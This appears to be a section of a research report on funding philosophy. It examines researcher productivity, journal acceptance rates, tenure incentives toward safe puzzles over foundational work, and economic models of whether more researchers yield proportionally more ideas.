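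Some of them gave up secure posts. Levinstein left a tenured position at the University of Illinois. Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* asked whether he was the first to do so, and a reader pointed to Titus.

It is unclear how many philosophers are leaving universities for AI companies. Luciano Floridi told The Economist that philosophy departments were "haemorrhaging" people. Leiter called this "obviously nonsense" in Leiter Reports' *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers*, because philosophers with doctorates still far outnumber jobs. He also complained that nobody had produced figures.

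Leiter is surely right about the numbers. Daily Nous names ten people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, equal to about 0.1 per cent of the 8,620 people who teach philosophy in American departments, and some of the ten never held a post in one. Even if the true number were ten times as high, it would be little more than 1 per cent. But losing three or four leading people could harm a small specialism, and departments cannot replace a leading decision theorist with just anyone from the surplus. The effect on research also depends on what the companies let the philosophers they hire do. A philosopher who publishes from Google DeepMind may have more time for research than she had as a professor, while one who works on unpublished training documents contributes to the company's products but much less to the literature.

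### How much does it matter who gets the money?

So far this report has treated each full-time equivalent of research as equal, whoever does the work. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) suggests that this could be badly wrong. It estimates that within major fields, a researcher at the 90th percentile of productivity produces about 52 times as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same time and money. The ratio falls to about 29 times after adjusting for narrower fields and other differences between researchers.

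They got these figures from the national survey of professors' working time, not from publication counts. The survey also gave each professor up to four hypothetical offers. One added $250,000 in guaranteed research funds over five years, another added $1 million over the same period, a third removed all administrative duties, and a fourth added 20 hours of duties a month. For each offer, respondents gave the lowest salary at which they would accept it.

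The idea is that researchers who expect to achieve more with extra resources will give up more salary to get them. In the simplest version, a researcher's output is her input multiplied by her productivity, α. If each unit of output is worth *p* to her, one more unit of input is worth *p*α. If the most salary she would give up for that unit is *W*, her productivity is *W*/*p*. Someone who would give up $20,000 of salary for a grant therefore counts as twice as productive as someone who would give up $10,000 for the same grant, provided they value output equally.

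The full model combines research funds *B* and research time *R* in the formula

*Y* = α *B*^γ *R*^(1−γ),

where *Y* is the knowledge produced and γ (gamma) measures how much a researcher's work depends on money as opposed to time. It also allows for differences in how much people care about pay, leisure and output, which it predicts from their other answers.

The humanities and related fields made up 19 per cent of the 4,003 professors in the sample, or about 760 people. But the 52-fold figure is for the whole sample, adjusted for differences between major fields, and there is no separate estimate for philosophers.

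Bertolotti and colleagues treat this estimate as an upper bound, with good reason. It relies on what researchers believe about their own productivity, so a mediocre but confident researcher would score well. The researchers were also answering questions about hypothetical offers, with no money at stake. And the method cannot separate a person's ability from advantages built up over a career. In its favour, people with higher estimated productivity tend to publish more and receive more citations, and citations in the sample are about as unequal as the estimates. This is only mildly reassuring for philosophy, where citation counts are small and partly reflect fashion.

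The most productive philosophers probably have research posts already, so researchers hired from the surplus of candidates may be less productive on average. If they were half as productive as current researchers, 1,900 of them would raise output by only 50 per cent, and doubling it would take 3,800 people and $380 million a year. But they could be just as good, because hiring committees choose among many strong candidates on little evidence.

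The gap also strengthens Chappell's case for backing individuals. Releasing a professor from one course in four adds about 0.065 of a full-time equivalent. If output rises in proportion to time, a professor at least 16 times as productive as a philosopher at the 10th percentile would produce more in that extra time than the other philosopher would in a full-time post. Both estimated ratios are well above 16. Such professors are hard to identify, however, because Bertolotti and colleagues inferred researchers' productivity from their beliefs about themselves, and applicants who knew that a grant depended on their answers could exaggerate.

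## How do publishing and hiring shape what philosophers work on?

A grant can fund an extra philosopher, but she still has to find a job when it ends. Candidates outnumber permanent posts, so hiring committees can be selective, and they look closely at what each candidate has published and where. Unless the grant requires her to work on a particular topic, she will probably choose questions on which she can quickly write a paper that referees will accept.

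### Getting a paper accepted

The Philosophy Journal Insight Project (2024) gathered figures for 2023 from philosophy journals and their websites. The 50 journals with known acceptance rates accepted 21.1 per cent of submissions on average. Rates were far lower at the most prestigious journals: 3.3 per cent at *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, 2.2 per cent at the *Philosophical Review* and 1.5 per cent at *Ethics*. Surveys in which authors report their own results probably overstate acceptance rates, according to *Insights from the American Philosophical Association's Journal Surveys Project* (Blog of the APA, 2024).

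*The Journal of Philosophy* publishes about thirty papers a year. From March to May 2024, it reported 238 submissions and four acceptances. An even lower acceptance rate circulated in 2025, based on one acceptance among the 403 papers received since January. Daily Nous' *Philosophy's Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025) noted that 108 of those papers were still awaiting a decision and that the count excluded papers submitted in 2024 and accepted in 2025.

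Authors also wait a long time for decisions. In PJIP's data, editors took an average of 14 days to reject a paper without sending it to referees, and review by referees took 95 days. A paper with a 21 per cent chance of acceptance at each journal and a 95-day wait for each verdict would need nearly five submissions on average, or about fifteen months. Quick rejections would shorten the wait, while trying the top journals first would lengthen it. A philosopher who finishes an ambitious paper in her fifth year may not have it accepted before her university decides whether to keep her.

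Competition for space has grown at some journals. *Ethics* received 510 papers in 2022 and accepted ten. By 1 July 2026 it had received 378 for the year, and its editor, Douglas Portmore, wrote in a comment on Daily Nous' *Utilitas Pausing Submissions, Bringing on More Editors* (2026) that the total might pass 700. *Utilitas* had stopped taking submissions to deal with a backlog. *The Journal of Philosophy* did the same in January 2026 and planned to reopen in August. Across all academic fields, Dahl reported in *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026), journals using one large submission system received 33 per cent more papers in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

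Submissions have not risen steadily at every philosophy journal. At the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, they rose from 403 in 2011 to 706 in 2020, fell to 501 in 2022 and rose again to 607 in 2024. To explain increases in submissions, readers of Daily Nous suggested that graduate students now submit routinely and that more papers come from Europe, Latin America and China. One reader wrote that twenty years ago a European philosopher could become a professor without publishing in English, but that this is hardly possible now. AI also makes papers quicker to write. Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) gives an estimate that 12 per cent of philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance.

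A journal that prints thirty papers a year still prints thirty when submissions double. If an extra philosopher gets a paper into it, another paper has to go elsewhere. Less selective journals can publish many of the papers it turns away, but publishing there helps an author's career less.

Editors also decide which subjects their journals accept. *The Journal of Philosophy* does not take mainly historical papers and, according to its guidelines, is not currently considering experimental philosophy, which uses surveys and experiments to study people's philosophical judgments. Referees may have a subtler effect. In the discussion on Daily Nous, one reader doubted that a journal would now accept W. V. O. Quine's "Two Dogmas of Empiricism", a highly influential 1951 paper whose argument is hard to follow in places. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran replied that as a referee he would have asked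 Quine to shorten the early sections and keep the later picture of beliefs as a connected web. But he conceded that referees find it easier to engage with arguments and ask for more precision in them.

That is only speculation about a paper written 75 years ago, but computer scientists have made a similar complaint. One researcher interviewed for *Everyone Else Does It* (2025) said that reviewers tend to reject papers that are too novel or too broad. A small correction to a well-known argument avoids both risks.

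### A six-year probation

Consider a philosopher who has six years to earn a permanent post and can work on one of two things. The first is a puzzle in an existing debate, on which she has a 50 per cent chance of publishing a paper in any given year. The second is a foundational problem, on which her yearly chance is 5 per cent. All these numbers are invented. If the years are independent and she publishes at most one paper a year, her chance of at least one paper in *n* years is

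1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*,

where *p* is the yearly chance. Over six years that comes to 98 per cent for the puzzle and 26 per cent for the foundational problem.

| What she needs | Chance with the puzzle | Chance with the foundational problem |
|---|---|---|
| One paper in two years | 75 per cent | 10 per cent |
| One paper in six years | 98 per cent | 26 per cent |
| Three papers in six years | 66 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
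| One paper in twelve years | over 99 per cent | 46 per cent |

Now suppose a paper on the puzzle is worth 1 unit to philosophy and a foundational result is worth 50. Over six years she would produce, on average, three papers on the puzzle, worth 3 units, or 0.3 foundational results, worth 15. Working on the foundational problem would therefore be worth five times as much to philosophy, but she would have a 74 per cent chance of losing her job.

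She could still rationally take the risk, but only if she valued success almost four times as much as keeping the post. Some people might value fame that much, but most would sensibly choose the puzzle, even if they cared a lot about philosophy and knew how valuable the other result would be.

Splitting her time between the projects is a compromise, but it substantially reduces her job security, by 13 percentage points. If spending half her time on each project halves her yearly chance of success on it, she has an 85 per cent chance of publishing something in six years and a 14 per cent chance of a foundational result.

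The first row of the table matters to funders because many research fellowships last only two or three years. A fellow hired from the surplus of candidates has even more reason than a professor on probation to choose the puzzle over the foundational problem. Real committees set their own standards, and there seem to be no recent figures on how many papers philosophy committees expect. But the more papers they expect, the worse a choice the foundational problem looks.

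Gross and Bergstrom (2023), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, explain why universities can't easily encourage risky research by rewarding people for trying. In their model, a researcher chooses how hard to work and how risky a project to attempt, but her colleagues see only the result. If she publishes nothing, they can't tell whether she took a risk and was unlucky or did no work. Rewarding failure generously would also reward idleness, so they reward publications, and researchers respond by choosing projects that reliably produce some.

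In the model, a researcher's payoff is the benefit she expects from her rewards minus the burden of her effort. Each additional unit of reward benefits her less than the one before, so she prefers a certain, modest reward to a gamble on a large one. Someone who cared mainly about discoveries could overcome this preference by offering enormous rewards for major results. But that would leave researchers worse off, and since they largely set their own rules for hiring and prestige, they don't do it.

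In this simple model, all researchers are alike and each attempts a single project, whereas real philosophers usually have several papers under way. But the model is meant for people who work alone or in small teams for months or years, as most philosophers do.

### Are the puzzles worth solving?

Several prominent philosophers think that many of the puzzles are nearly worthless. If they are right, the pull towards puzzles does harm by drawing philosophers away from more valuable foundational problems.

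Daniel Dennett's *Higher Order Truths about Chmess*, a 2006 essay addressed to graduate students, compares some philosophical work to proving truths about chmess, an invented version of chess in which the king can move two squares instead of one. Chmess has as many truths to prove as chess, and proving them could take just as much ingenuity, but there is no reason to care about them because nobody plays the game. Dennett feared that young philosophers could build careers on something similar, by correcting one another's mistakes in a debate that should never have started. He suggested checking whether anyone outside academic philosophy can be made to care about the answer, and whether bright undergraduates can see the point.

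Philip Kitcher's "Philosophy Inside Out" (2011) begins with a parable about musicians who devote themselves to ever more difficult finger exercises and look down on colleagues who still play pieces for an audience. He thought English-speaking philosophy had made the same mistake by treating technical questions about language, knowledge and metaphysics as central, and questions about how to live, or what to make of science, as peripheral. He wanted philosophers to reverse that order and judge technical work by what it contributes to questions people face.

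Elijah Millgram's *The Great Endarkenment* (2015) argues that specialists develop their own standards for a good argument, and that outsiders can't tell whether those standards are any good. This is also true of philosophers looking at one another's specialties. If only the twenty people who work on a puzzle can judge papers about it, they also referee those papers, and all twenty have an interest in people continuing to work on the puzzle. A foundation would therefore learn very little by asking them whether the topic deserved more money.

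All three complaints, if right, weaken the case for general funding, because doubling the number of philosophers might just double the amount of work on unimportant problems like chmess.

Timothy Williamson is the best-known defender of technical work. His *Must do better* (2006) argues that philosophers knew more about truth and realism than they had forty years earlier, because they had learned to state their ideas with great logical precision. He wanted philosophers to work more precisely still, with mathematics as their model. When a theory is precise enough to be proved wrong, philosophers can learn from its failure, whereas a vague theory can survive any objection. On this view, a seemingly minor dispute over a definition may be the only way to test a grand theory.

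Kitcher's book *What's the Use of Philosophy?* (2023) repeats the charge that much analytic philosophy, the style dominant in English-speaking departments, has lost its audience because it offers people nothing useful. Williamson replies in *Philip Kitcher's Purge of Philosophy* (2024) with the story of Plato's lecture on the Good. The audience expected to hear about health and wealth, and most people left disgruntled when Plato talked about numbers and astronomy. The story suggests that an audience's boredom is weak evidence that philosophical work is worthless.

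Some technical work has been useful outside philosophy. In the 1950s Arthur Prior devised a logic of tenses, with symbols for "it will be the case that" and "it was the case that", partly to examine an ancient argument that the future is already fixed. In 1977 the computer scientist Amir Pnueli adapted this kind of logic to check that programs behave correctly over time, and engineers still use logics derived from it to check chip designs. Gettier reportedly wrote up his counterexamples about knowledge because he needed a publication to get tenure.

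But these cases are famous because they succeeded, and nobody has counted how many puzzles from the 1950s produced nothing useful, so they cannot show that the average puzzle is worth working on. Dennett's checks would also reject some useful work. Prior's question about the future would probably have passed them, but many of the formal details that Pnueli needed would not. The best defence of puzzles is that some of them matter and it is hard to know in advance which. That is a reason to fund a variety of puzzles, but not to have so many people working on the same few.

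### Competition for credit

Selfish motives can help to produce that variety. Under what sociologists call the priority rule, the first person to publish a discovery gets the credit for it. Heesen and Bright (2021), in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, describe this rule as a major reason for researchers to share their findings. It can also make it worthwhile to work where there are fewer rivals.

Kitcher worked out the consequences in "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990). To illustrate his argument with invented numbers, suppose four philosophers can each try one of two approaches to a problem. The first has a 56 per cent chance of success if all four pursue it and a 52 per cent chance if three do. The second has a 15 per cent chance if one person pursues it and a 22 per cent chance if two do. If everyone chose the more promising approach, all four would choose the first.

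Suppose instead that they want credit, and that those who worked on a successful approach share it equally. With all four on the first approach, each can expect 56/4 = 14 per cent of the credit for a solution. Anyone who moves to the second can expect 15 per cent, so one moves. The remaining three can now expect about 17 per cent each, and none gains by following, because two people on the second approach could expect only 11 per cent each. If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the move raises the chance that at least one works from 56 to 59 per cent. If the first approach has a 45 per cent chance with two people, no other division of the four gives a higher chance of a solution.

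Michael Strevens's "The Role of the Priority Rule in Science" (2003) argues that giving all the credit to the first discoverer leads researchers to divide themselves among projects better than several other reward schemes would. A second discovery of the same thing adds little to what society knows, so this rule roughly matches the reward to the benefit.

Both models assume that everyone can tell when a problem has been solved. Chemists usually can, but philosophers still disagree about nearly all the big questions, and they mostly give credit for publishing something that others discuss. This still encourages them to spread out, because referees reject papers that repeat old points, but only across questions on which a new paper is possible. It doesn't draw people to a problem that needs ten years of work before there is anything to publish. The incentive to spread out is also weaker where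 credit depends on joining a debate that many people already follow, because attention is limited and a paper on a topic nobody else works on may have no readers.

### Remedies that cost little

The simplest proposal is to stop counting papers. In 2015 the philosopher Jennifer Whiting suggested that universities judge candidates for tenure and promotion only on the work they choose as their best, limited to three to five articles or a book. *Time for Slow Philosophy* revives the idea as a response to AI, which makes barely publishable papers easier to produce. Critics objected that Whiting's proposal penalises people who do a lot of good-enough work.

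In the invented example, a committee that asks for one excellent paper instead of three raises the chance of surviving while working on the foundational problem from 0.2 per cent to 26 per cent. The change costs almost nothing, but 26 per cent is still frighteningly low for someone with rent to pay. There appears to be no study of whether departments that limit submissions in this way get bolder work.

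Remco Heesen and Liam Kofi Bright want to abolish peer review before publication. Authors would put papers online when they thought them ready, and journals would later select and review the best of them. Heesen and Bright argue that this would remove long delays and weaken the power of a few editors and referees. Careers would then depend more on how the whole profession received a paper over time. The change would also save money. Heesen puts the cost of publishing a paper at about $5,000 in a journal and $15 in an online archive, according to Research Professional News.

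Heesen and Bright rely partly on evidence that reviewers are poor judges. Studies of reviewing, mostly in the sciences, have generally found that one reviewer's opinion of a paper is a poor guide to another's. *Peer review may not be such a bad idea*, a published reply, objects that Heesen and Bright ignore the burden of changing systems and the protection against bias that review before publication may give. An unknown author can get into a leading journal because the referees don't know who she is, whereas readers of an open archive might look first at papers by people they have heard of. Heesen and Bright accept that evidence on this point is lacking.

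Mathematicians and physicists already work in much this way, so the system is workable, but Heesen and Bright knew of no detailed comparative studies of whether it makes research better. In *Publishing Without Journals*, Lorig (2026) proposes a similar system with signed public reviews and points out that each component already exists somewhere.

Removing hostile referees would probably have only a modest effect on what philosophers work on. Suppose such referees accounted for half the difficulty of publishing foundational work, so that removing them doubled the yearly chance of publishing a paper from 5 to 10 per cent. The chance of publishing at least one in six years would rise from 26 to 47 per cent. Working on a puzzle would still be much safer. A young philosopher would also still need someone to recognise her foundational work before the tenure decision, when it would have had little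 time to collect citations.

Editors could also ask for different papers. *Philosophy & Public Affairs* got a new editorial team in 2024 (Crooked Timber, *Philosophy & Public Affairs is not dead yet*, 2024), and its editors have since asked for papers that try to change paradigms rather than make minor moves in long debates. This requires no extra money, but an author could spend three years on such a paper, and the referees may not share the editors' taste.

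Prizes reward results directly, so they don't pay for idleness, but they are usually too small to outweigh career concerns. *The Journal of Philosophy* offers $10,000 every three years for an article on particular themes, which can't replace a salary. Larger prizes tend to go to people who have had permanent posts for decades. A prize may have more effect by drawing attention to a topic. Jin, Ma and Uzzi's 2021 article "Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics" compared scientific topics whose researchers had won prizes with similar topics, and found that the prizewinning topics later produced about 40 per cent more papers. Judges may have picked topics that were about to grow anyway, and nobody seems to have tried the comparison in philosophy.

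Longer contracts have the best evidence behind them, though it again comes from science. The sociologist James Evans told Inside Science that researchers funded project by project can hardly spread their risks, and suggested funding people instead, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tested this in "Incentives and Creativity" (2011) by comparing the institute's investigators, who get long-term support and some tolerance of early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary federal grants. The institute's investigators produced many more highly cited papers but also more flops, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks. Since the institute chose them, some of the difference may come from unmeasured talent.

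Job security, even the long-term security of tenure, may not be enough to encourage ambitious work. Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep (2018) examined whether economists take bigger risks in their research after getting tenure. They found that both the number of papers and the share that became highly cited peaked around the tenure decision and fell for the next ten years, while the number of poorly cited papers rose. By then the economists had spent years doing safe work, and they no longer had much to lose by working less. The medical investigators, by contrast, faced a review after several years that could end their funding. A philosophy funder could copy that arrangement with renewable fellowships of five to seven years. These would cost no more per year of research than short fellowships, but if the budget for each round is fixed, they would support fewer people at a time.

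## Would twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas?

Suppose a funder hires well, offers long fellowships and doubles the number of full-time researchers in a field. The field may still produce far less than twice as many new ideas. Economists have studied this problem for industry and the natural sciences, because they regard new ideas as a main source of economic growth. Many of them start from an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

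d*A*/d*t* = θ *L*^λ *A*^φ

*A* is the stock of ideas people have already found, and d*A*/d*t* is the rate at which they add new ones. *L* is the number of researchers. The constant θ (theta) covers everything else that affects their output, such as the quality of their methods. The exponent λ is, as before, the elasticity of new ideas with respect to researchers. The exponent φ is positive if old ideas help researchers find new ones, and negative if each idea makes the next harder to find. Economists first used the equation for whole economies, but according to *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) they have since applied it to computing hardware, agriculture and medicine.

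Doubling the number of researchers, *L*, immediately multiplies the rate of new ideas by 2^λ. The value of φ makes no difference at first, because the stock of ideas has had no time to change, but it matters later. Suppose two fields start with the same stock of ideas, and one always has twice as many researchers as the other. If φ is below 1, the larger field will have about 2^(λ/(1−φ)) times as many ideas once both have found far more than they started with.

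| λ | New ideas per year, at once | Total ideas in the long run, if φ = 0.5 | Total ideas in the long run, if φ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 times | 4.00 times | 1.41 times |
| 0.75 | 1.68 times | 2.83 times | 1.30 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 2.00 times | 1.19 times |

With a λ of 0.75, doubling the number of researchers produces 68 per cent more new ideas at first. If φ is 0.5, the larger field's lead then grows, because its researchers can build on their own extra results. If φ is −1, they use up the easy ideas sooner, and the field ends up with only 30 per cent more ideas in total. In an old field this could take centuries, so over a few years λ matters much more than φ.

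### Duplication

The usual reason to expect a λ below 1 is that researchers duplicate one another's work. Suppose that 100 new ideas are within reach this year and that each researcher finds one of them at random. Fifty researchers will find about 40 different ideas, because some will find the same one. A hundred researchers will find about 63. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the number of ideas by 1.6, which corresponds to a λ of 0.68.

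The result depends heavily on how crowded the field is. If only 20 ideas were within reach, 50 researchers would find about 18 of them, so another 50 would add very little, and λ would be about 0.1. With 1,000 ideas within reach, λ would be about 0.96.

Researchers don't choose what to work on at random. They read one another's papers, and competition for credit gives them a reason to spread out, as in Kitcher's model. But fashion and cautious referees draw them back to the same few debates.

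Doubling the number of researchers can also produce less than twice as many ideas because the new recruits are less able than the people already in the field, or because the field grows too suddenly to absorb them. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) expect both problems, and duplication, to be milder if the growth is gradual. They also mention that doubling the number of researchers could more than double the ideas (λ above 1) if researchers in a larger network help one another enough.

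Bloom and colleagues say that economists have not agreed on a value for λ. They assume 1 in their main calculations and try 0.75 as a check. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled the published estimates and found a much lower average of about 0.2. At that value, doubling research resources would produce only about 15 per cent more new ideas.

That average is a poor guide to philosophy. The estimates come from research on economic growth, they vary widely, and Sequeira and Neves found some evidence that journals had published a biased selection of them. Estimates also tended to be higher when economists measured research by the labour put into it, and labour is nearly all that philosophical research needs. Still, an average of 0.2 is a reason not to assume that λ is close to 1.

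### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Even if λ is 1, each idea may take more work than the last. One possible reason is that researchers solve the easy problems first, leaving the harder ones.

The economist Benjamin Jones proposed another reason, which he calls the burden of knowledge. A newcomer has to learn what others have found before she can add to it, and there is more to learn every year. She can spend longer studying, which leaves fewer years for research, or she can learn a narrower subject and rely on colleagues for the rest. For example, Ted Hoff had the original idea for the microprocessor and Stan Mazor helped him develop it, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip, so they needed a third engineer, Federico Faggin.

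Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, looked in American patent records for signs that inventors were specializing more and training for longer. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the 1990s, with increases in all 36 categories of technology. Inventors working alone became less likely to switch fields between patents. The age at which inventors first received a patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade, though he could find birth dates for only about 55,000 inventors, who were not a random sample. One would expect these trends if the burden of knowledge were growing, but teams may also have grown for other reasons, such as cheaper communication.

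Bloom and colleagues tried to measure the total effect. They define research productivity as the percentage growth of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. They seldom had a headcount, so they divided research spending by the wage of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Maintaining that steady growth of about 35 per cent a year took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity had fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level. Even their most conservative count of researchers gave an eightfold fall.

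They found that research effort across the American economy had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had slowed somewhat. Research productivity fell by about 5.3 per cent a year, or by half every 13 years. These figures assume a λ of 1. With a λ of 0.75, the halving takes 17 years, because duplication among a growing number of researchers would then explain part of why ideas seemed harder to find. They found similar declines for most crops and diseases, although by one measure research on cotton became more productive.

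#### Counting in percentages

These results depend on whether growth is measured in percentages or in absolute amounts. In a later review of the debate, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy gives the example of American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from about 100 bushels to about 150. Percentage growth slowed from 1.5 to 1 per cent a year, so research productivity fell by a third on that measure, but it didn't fall when measured in bushels.

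The difference is far greater for chips. The number of transistors per chip doubled every two years for 43 years, so by the end chipmakers were adding about three million times as many per chip each year as at the start. They had 18 times as many researchers, so the gain per researcher rose about 165,000-fold. By the percentage measure, productivity fell 18-fold.

In Jones's equation, Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips imply a φ of about 0.8. Each advance made the next absolute gain easier, but not enough to keep percentage growth constant without more researchers. Their figures for the whole economy imply a φ of about −2.4, which is severe depletion in both absolute and percentage terms. They measure in percentages because economists want to explain steady percentage growth in incomes, and they concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more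 accurate title.

Another objection is that progress comes mainly from new kinds of technology. People invented cars instead of breeding faster horses, so a study of horse breeding would find falling research productivity and miss the car. Bloom and colleagues have a good reply, since the figures for the whole economy include new technologies and still show a decline. But productivity growth can also slow for reasons unrelated to research.

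#### Ideas and growth

An article in the magazine Asterisk gives a farming example of that problem. If plant breeders develop better seeds and farmers don't buy them, yields stagnate even though the research succeeded. Anyone who measures ideas by yields will then wrongly conclude that the breeders have run out of ideas.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, measured ideas and growth separately. They linked American patents to census records of firms from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Citations per dollar and highly original patents per dollar also ended higher than they began. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. The decline was in the part of firms' growth that their own patents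 could not explain.

This is strong evidence against the view that inventors in general are running out of ideas, but it isn't decisive. Patents are only a rough measure of ideas, and many important ideas are never patented. Fort and colleagues also suggest that firms may now be learning less from one another's ideas, which would reduce growth without showing up in a firm's own patents.

Their figures are less encouraging about λ. When a firm increased its research spending by 1 per cent, its patents rose by 0.26 per cent in the late 1970s and by 0.48 per cent in the 2010s. At the later rate, a firm that doubled its spending would get only about 39 per cent more patents, even though the study finds ideas as plentiful as ever. These are correlations within firms, so the extra spending may not have caused the extra patents, and a firm's returns can differ from those of a whole field.

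### What bigger grants buy

Some economists have studied how many more papers a researcher publishes when she gets more grant money. This doesn't measure λ, because it concerns one researcher's budget rather than the number of researchers in a field.

In a preliminary draft titled *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science*, Mairesse, Pezzoni and colleagues (2018) followed 240 scientists and engineers at a small, highly selective American university from 2000 to 2010. They credited a paper to a grant if the professor had written it with a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher paid from that grant. They compared each professor's own record across years, so they could rule out the explanation that better scientists simply win more money.

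They found that the number of papers rose with total funding, with an elasticity of 0.33, while the papers' average quality fell, with an elasticity of −0.11. Doubling a professor's funding would therefore produce about 26 per cent more papers, in journals with an average impact factor about 7 per cent lower. The impact factor measures how often a journal's articles are cited, so it is a poor guide to the quality of any particular paper. Multiplying the two effects gives a gain of about 17 per cent in output weighted by impact factor.

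How funders divided the money also mattered. Among professors with the same total funding, those with more grants published more papers but in weaker journals. One explanation is that each grant requires its own applications and reports. In a 2007 survey that Mairesse and colleagues cite, American academics with federal grants spent 42 per cent of their research time administering them.

Most of the earlier studies they review compare people who won a grant with people who didn't, and tend to find small effects. A grant from the US National Institutes of Health raised a scientist's publications by 7 per cent over five years, and one from New Zealand's Marsden Fund was associated with 3 to 5 per cent more papers a year. One possible reason for the small effects is that unsuccessful applicants find money elsewhere. A study of Italian biotechnologists that did consider the size of the grant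 found an elasticity of 0.6.

Mairesse and colleagues left out the humanities and social sciences because funding and publishing habits in those fields are so different. A biologist with a larger grant may hire two students and then have to supervise them, while a philosopher with a larger grant mostly gets more time for her own work. Extra money might therefore increase the philosopher's output more. But the decline in quality could easily occur in philosophy too, since referees and hiring committees already reward small, safe papers.

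### Important results

A field may produce plenty of papers and still make few important discoveries. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in the 1970s that the two grow at very different rates. In *Epistemetrics* (2006), he points out that textbooks and histories feature the big findings and give the small ones "a footnote at best".

Rescher observed that the resources going into science had grown exponentially, while the number of first-rate discoveries had grown only by a steady amount in each period. He inferred that first-rate results grow with the logarithm of effort:

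*F* = *k* log *R*

where *F* is the number of first-rate results so far, *R* is all the effort spent to get them and *k* is a constant. Every doubling of *R* then adds the same number of results. Suppose a field went from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years of work and made five major discoveries along the way. It would need another 2,000 researcher-years for the next five, and 4,000 for the five after that.

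Even under Rescher's law, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery at first, because *R* is the total effort so far. If 100 people would take 20 years to make the next five discoveries, 200 people would take ten. The law describes a very severe form of depletion, but it does not imply duplication.

Rescher explained the law partly by the limits of instruments, which philosophers hardly use, so it might hold only in sciences that need ever more expensive instruments. But Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, derived a similar law without mentioning instruments. He assumed that a field contains many separate problems of widely varying difficulty, and that researchers tend to take the best opportunities first. He expects returns to be better than the law predicts when a field is very young and worse when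 it is nearly exhausted.

Some evidence from mathematics supports Rescher. Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested his law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. It fitted both subjects about equally well, except in their early phases, when first-rate work grew more like the square root of effort. At that rate, doubling the total effort to date raises the total amount of first-rate work by 41 per cent. The evidence is indirect, because Wagner-Döbler counted first-rate contributors rather than first-rate results. But it is relevant to philosophy, because mathematicians also worked with little more than pen and paper. He also found no diminishing returns for theorems and formulas in general, so a subject can apparently keep producing many results while important ones become rarer.

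### Does this apply to philosophy?

Nobody appears to have measured λ or φ for philosophy. The main obstacle is that ideas are hard to count. Clancy points out that even studies of science measure only proxies for ideas, and philosophy lacks proxies such as patents and crop yields. One proxy he describes is the number of different phrases in a fixed sample of paper titles. By that measure, the range of concepts in science grew for most of the period since 1900 but has narrowed since about 2005. The same measure could be used to compare branches of philosophy that grew at different speeds, although new phrases are not always new ideas.

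The finding that research productivity halves every 13 years certainly does not apply to philosophy, because it concerns percentage growth, and it makes little sense to measure progress in ethics as a percentage. The useful question is whether a new argument or theory of a given importance takes more work than it used to.

There is a fair case that twice as many philosophers would produce fewer than twice as many worthwhile ideas, because many philosophical problems offer only a few simple positions. On free will, for example, two basic questions are whether earlier events determine everything people do, and whether people could be free if they did. Two yes-or-no questions allow four combinations, and philosophers have already defended all of them. A newcomer could combine ten questions to get 1,024 possible theories, but most would interest nobody. This fits Chalmers's observation that philosophical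 argument tends to produce more sophisticated disagreement.

Yet philosophers also get new problems from science and medicine. Einstein's special theory of relativity implies that observers moving relative to one another can disagree about which distant events are happening now, which is a difficulty for the view that only the present exists. After surgeons cut the connection between the two halves of some epileptic patients' brains, philosophers asked whether one person could have two minds. In Stoljar's terms, these are new questions about old topics, and they may still have simple answers left to find.

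Fort and colleagues found something similar in technology, where highly original patents surged during the personal computer and internet boom and then declined. If philosophy works the same way, extra researchers will achieve the most soon after a new question appears. But doubling the number of philosophers does not double the number of new sciences that raise such questions, so at some point more philosophers would be sharing the same supply of them.

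Philosophers can also reopen old problems by finding a neglected assumption in a debate that others considered finished. The definition of knowledge seemed nearly settled until Gettier published his counterexamples, and virtue ethics returned to the centre of moral philosophy after Elizabeth Anscombe attacked its rivals in 1958. But philosophers who return to old problems may spend years rediscovering what a medieval author already said.

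The burden of knowledge probably varies widely within philosophy. A philosopher who works on quantum mechanics must also learn the physics, and because philosophers mostly write alone, she usually can't leave that part to a colleague. Gettier, by contrast, needed very little background to write his three-page paper. Part of the burden comes from the profession's own habits, since referees now expect authors to discuss the recent literature on even a simple question.

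The example of random searching suggests that λ depends on how many people are already looking in the same place. Philosophy as a whole is not crowded, since the average major question gets the equivalent of fewer than 16 full-time researchers in the United States. λ could be close to 1 on a neglected topic, or above 1 if the first few researchers have nobody to criticise their drafts. It could be far lower in a fashionable debate where dozens of people are answering the same few papers.

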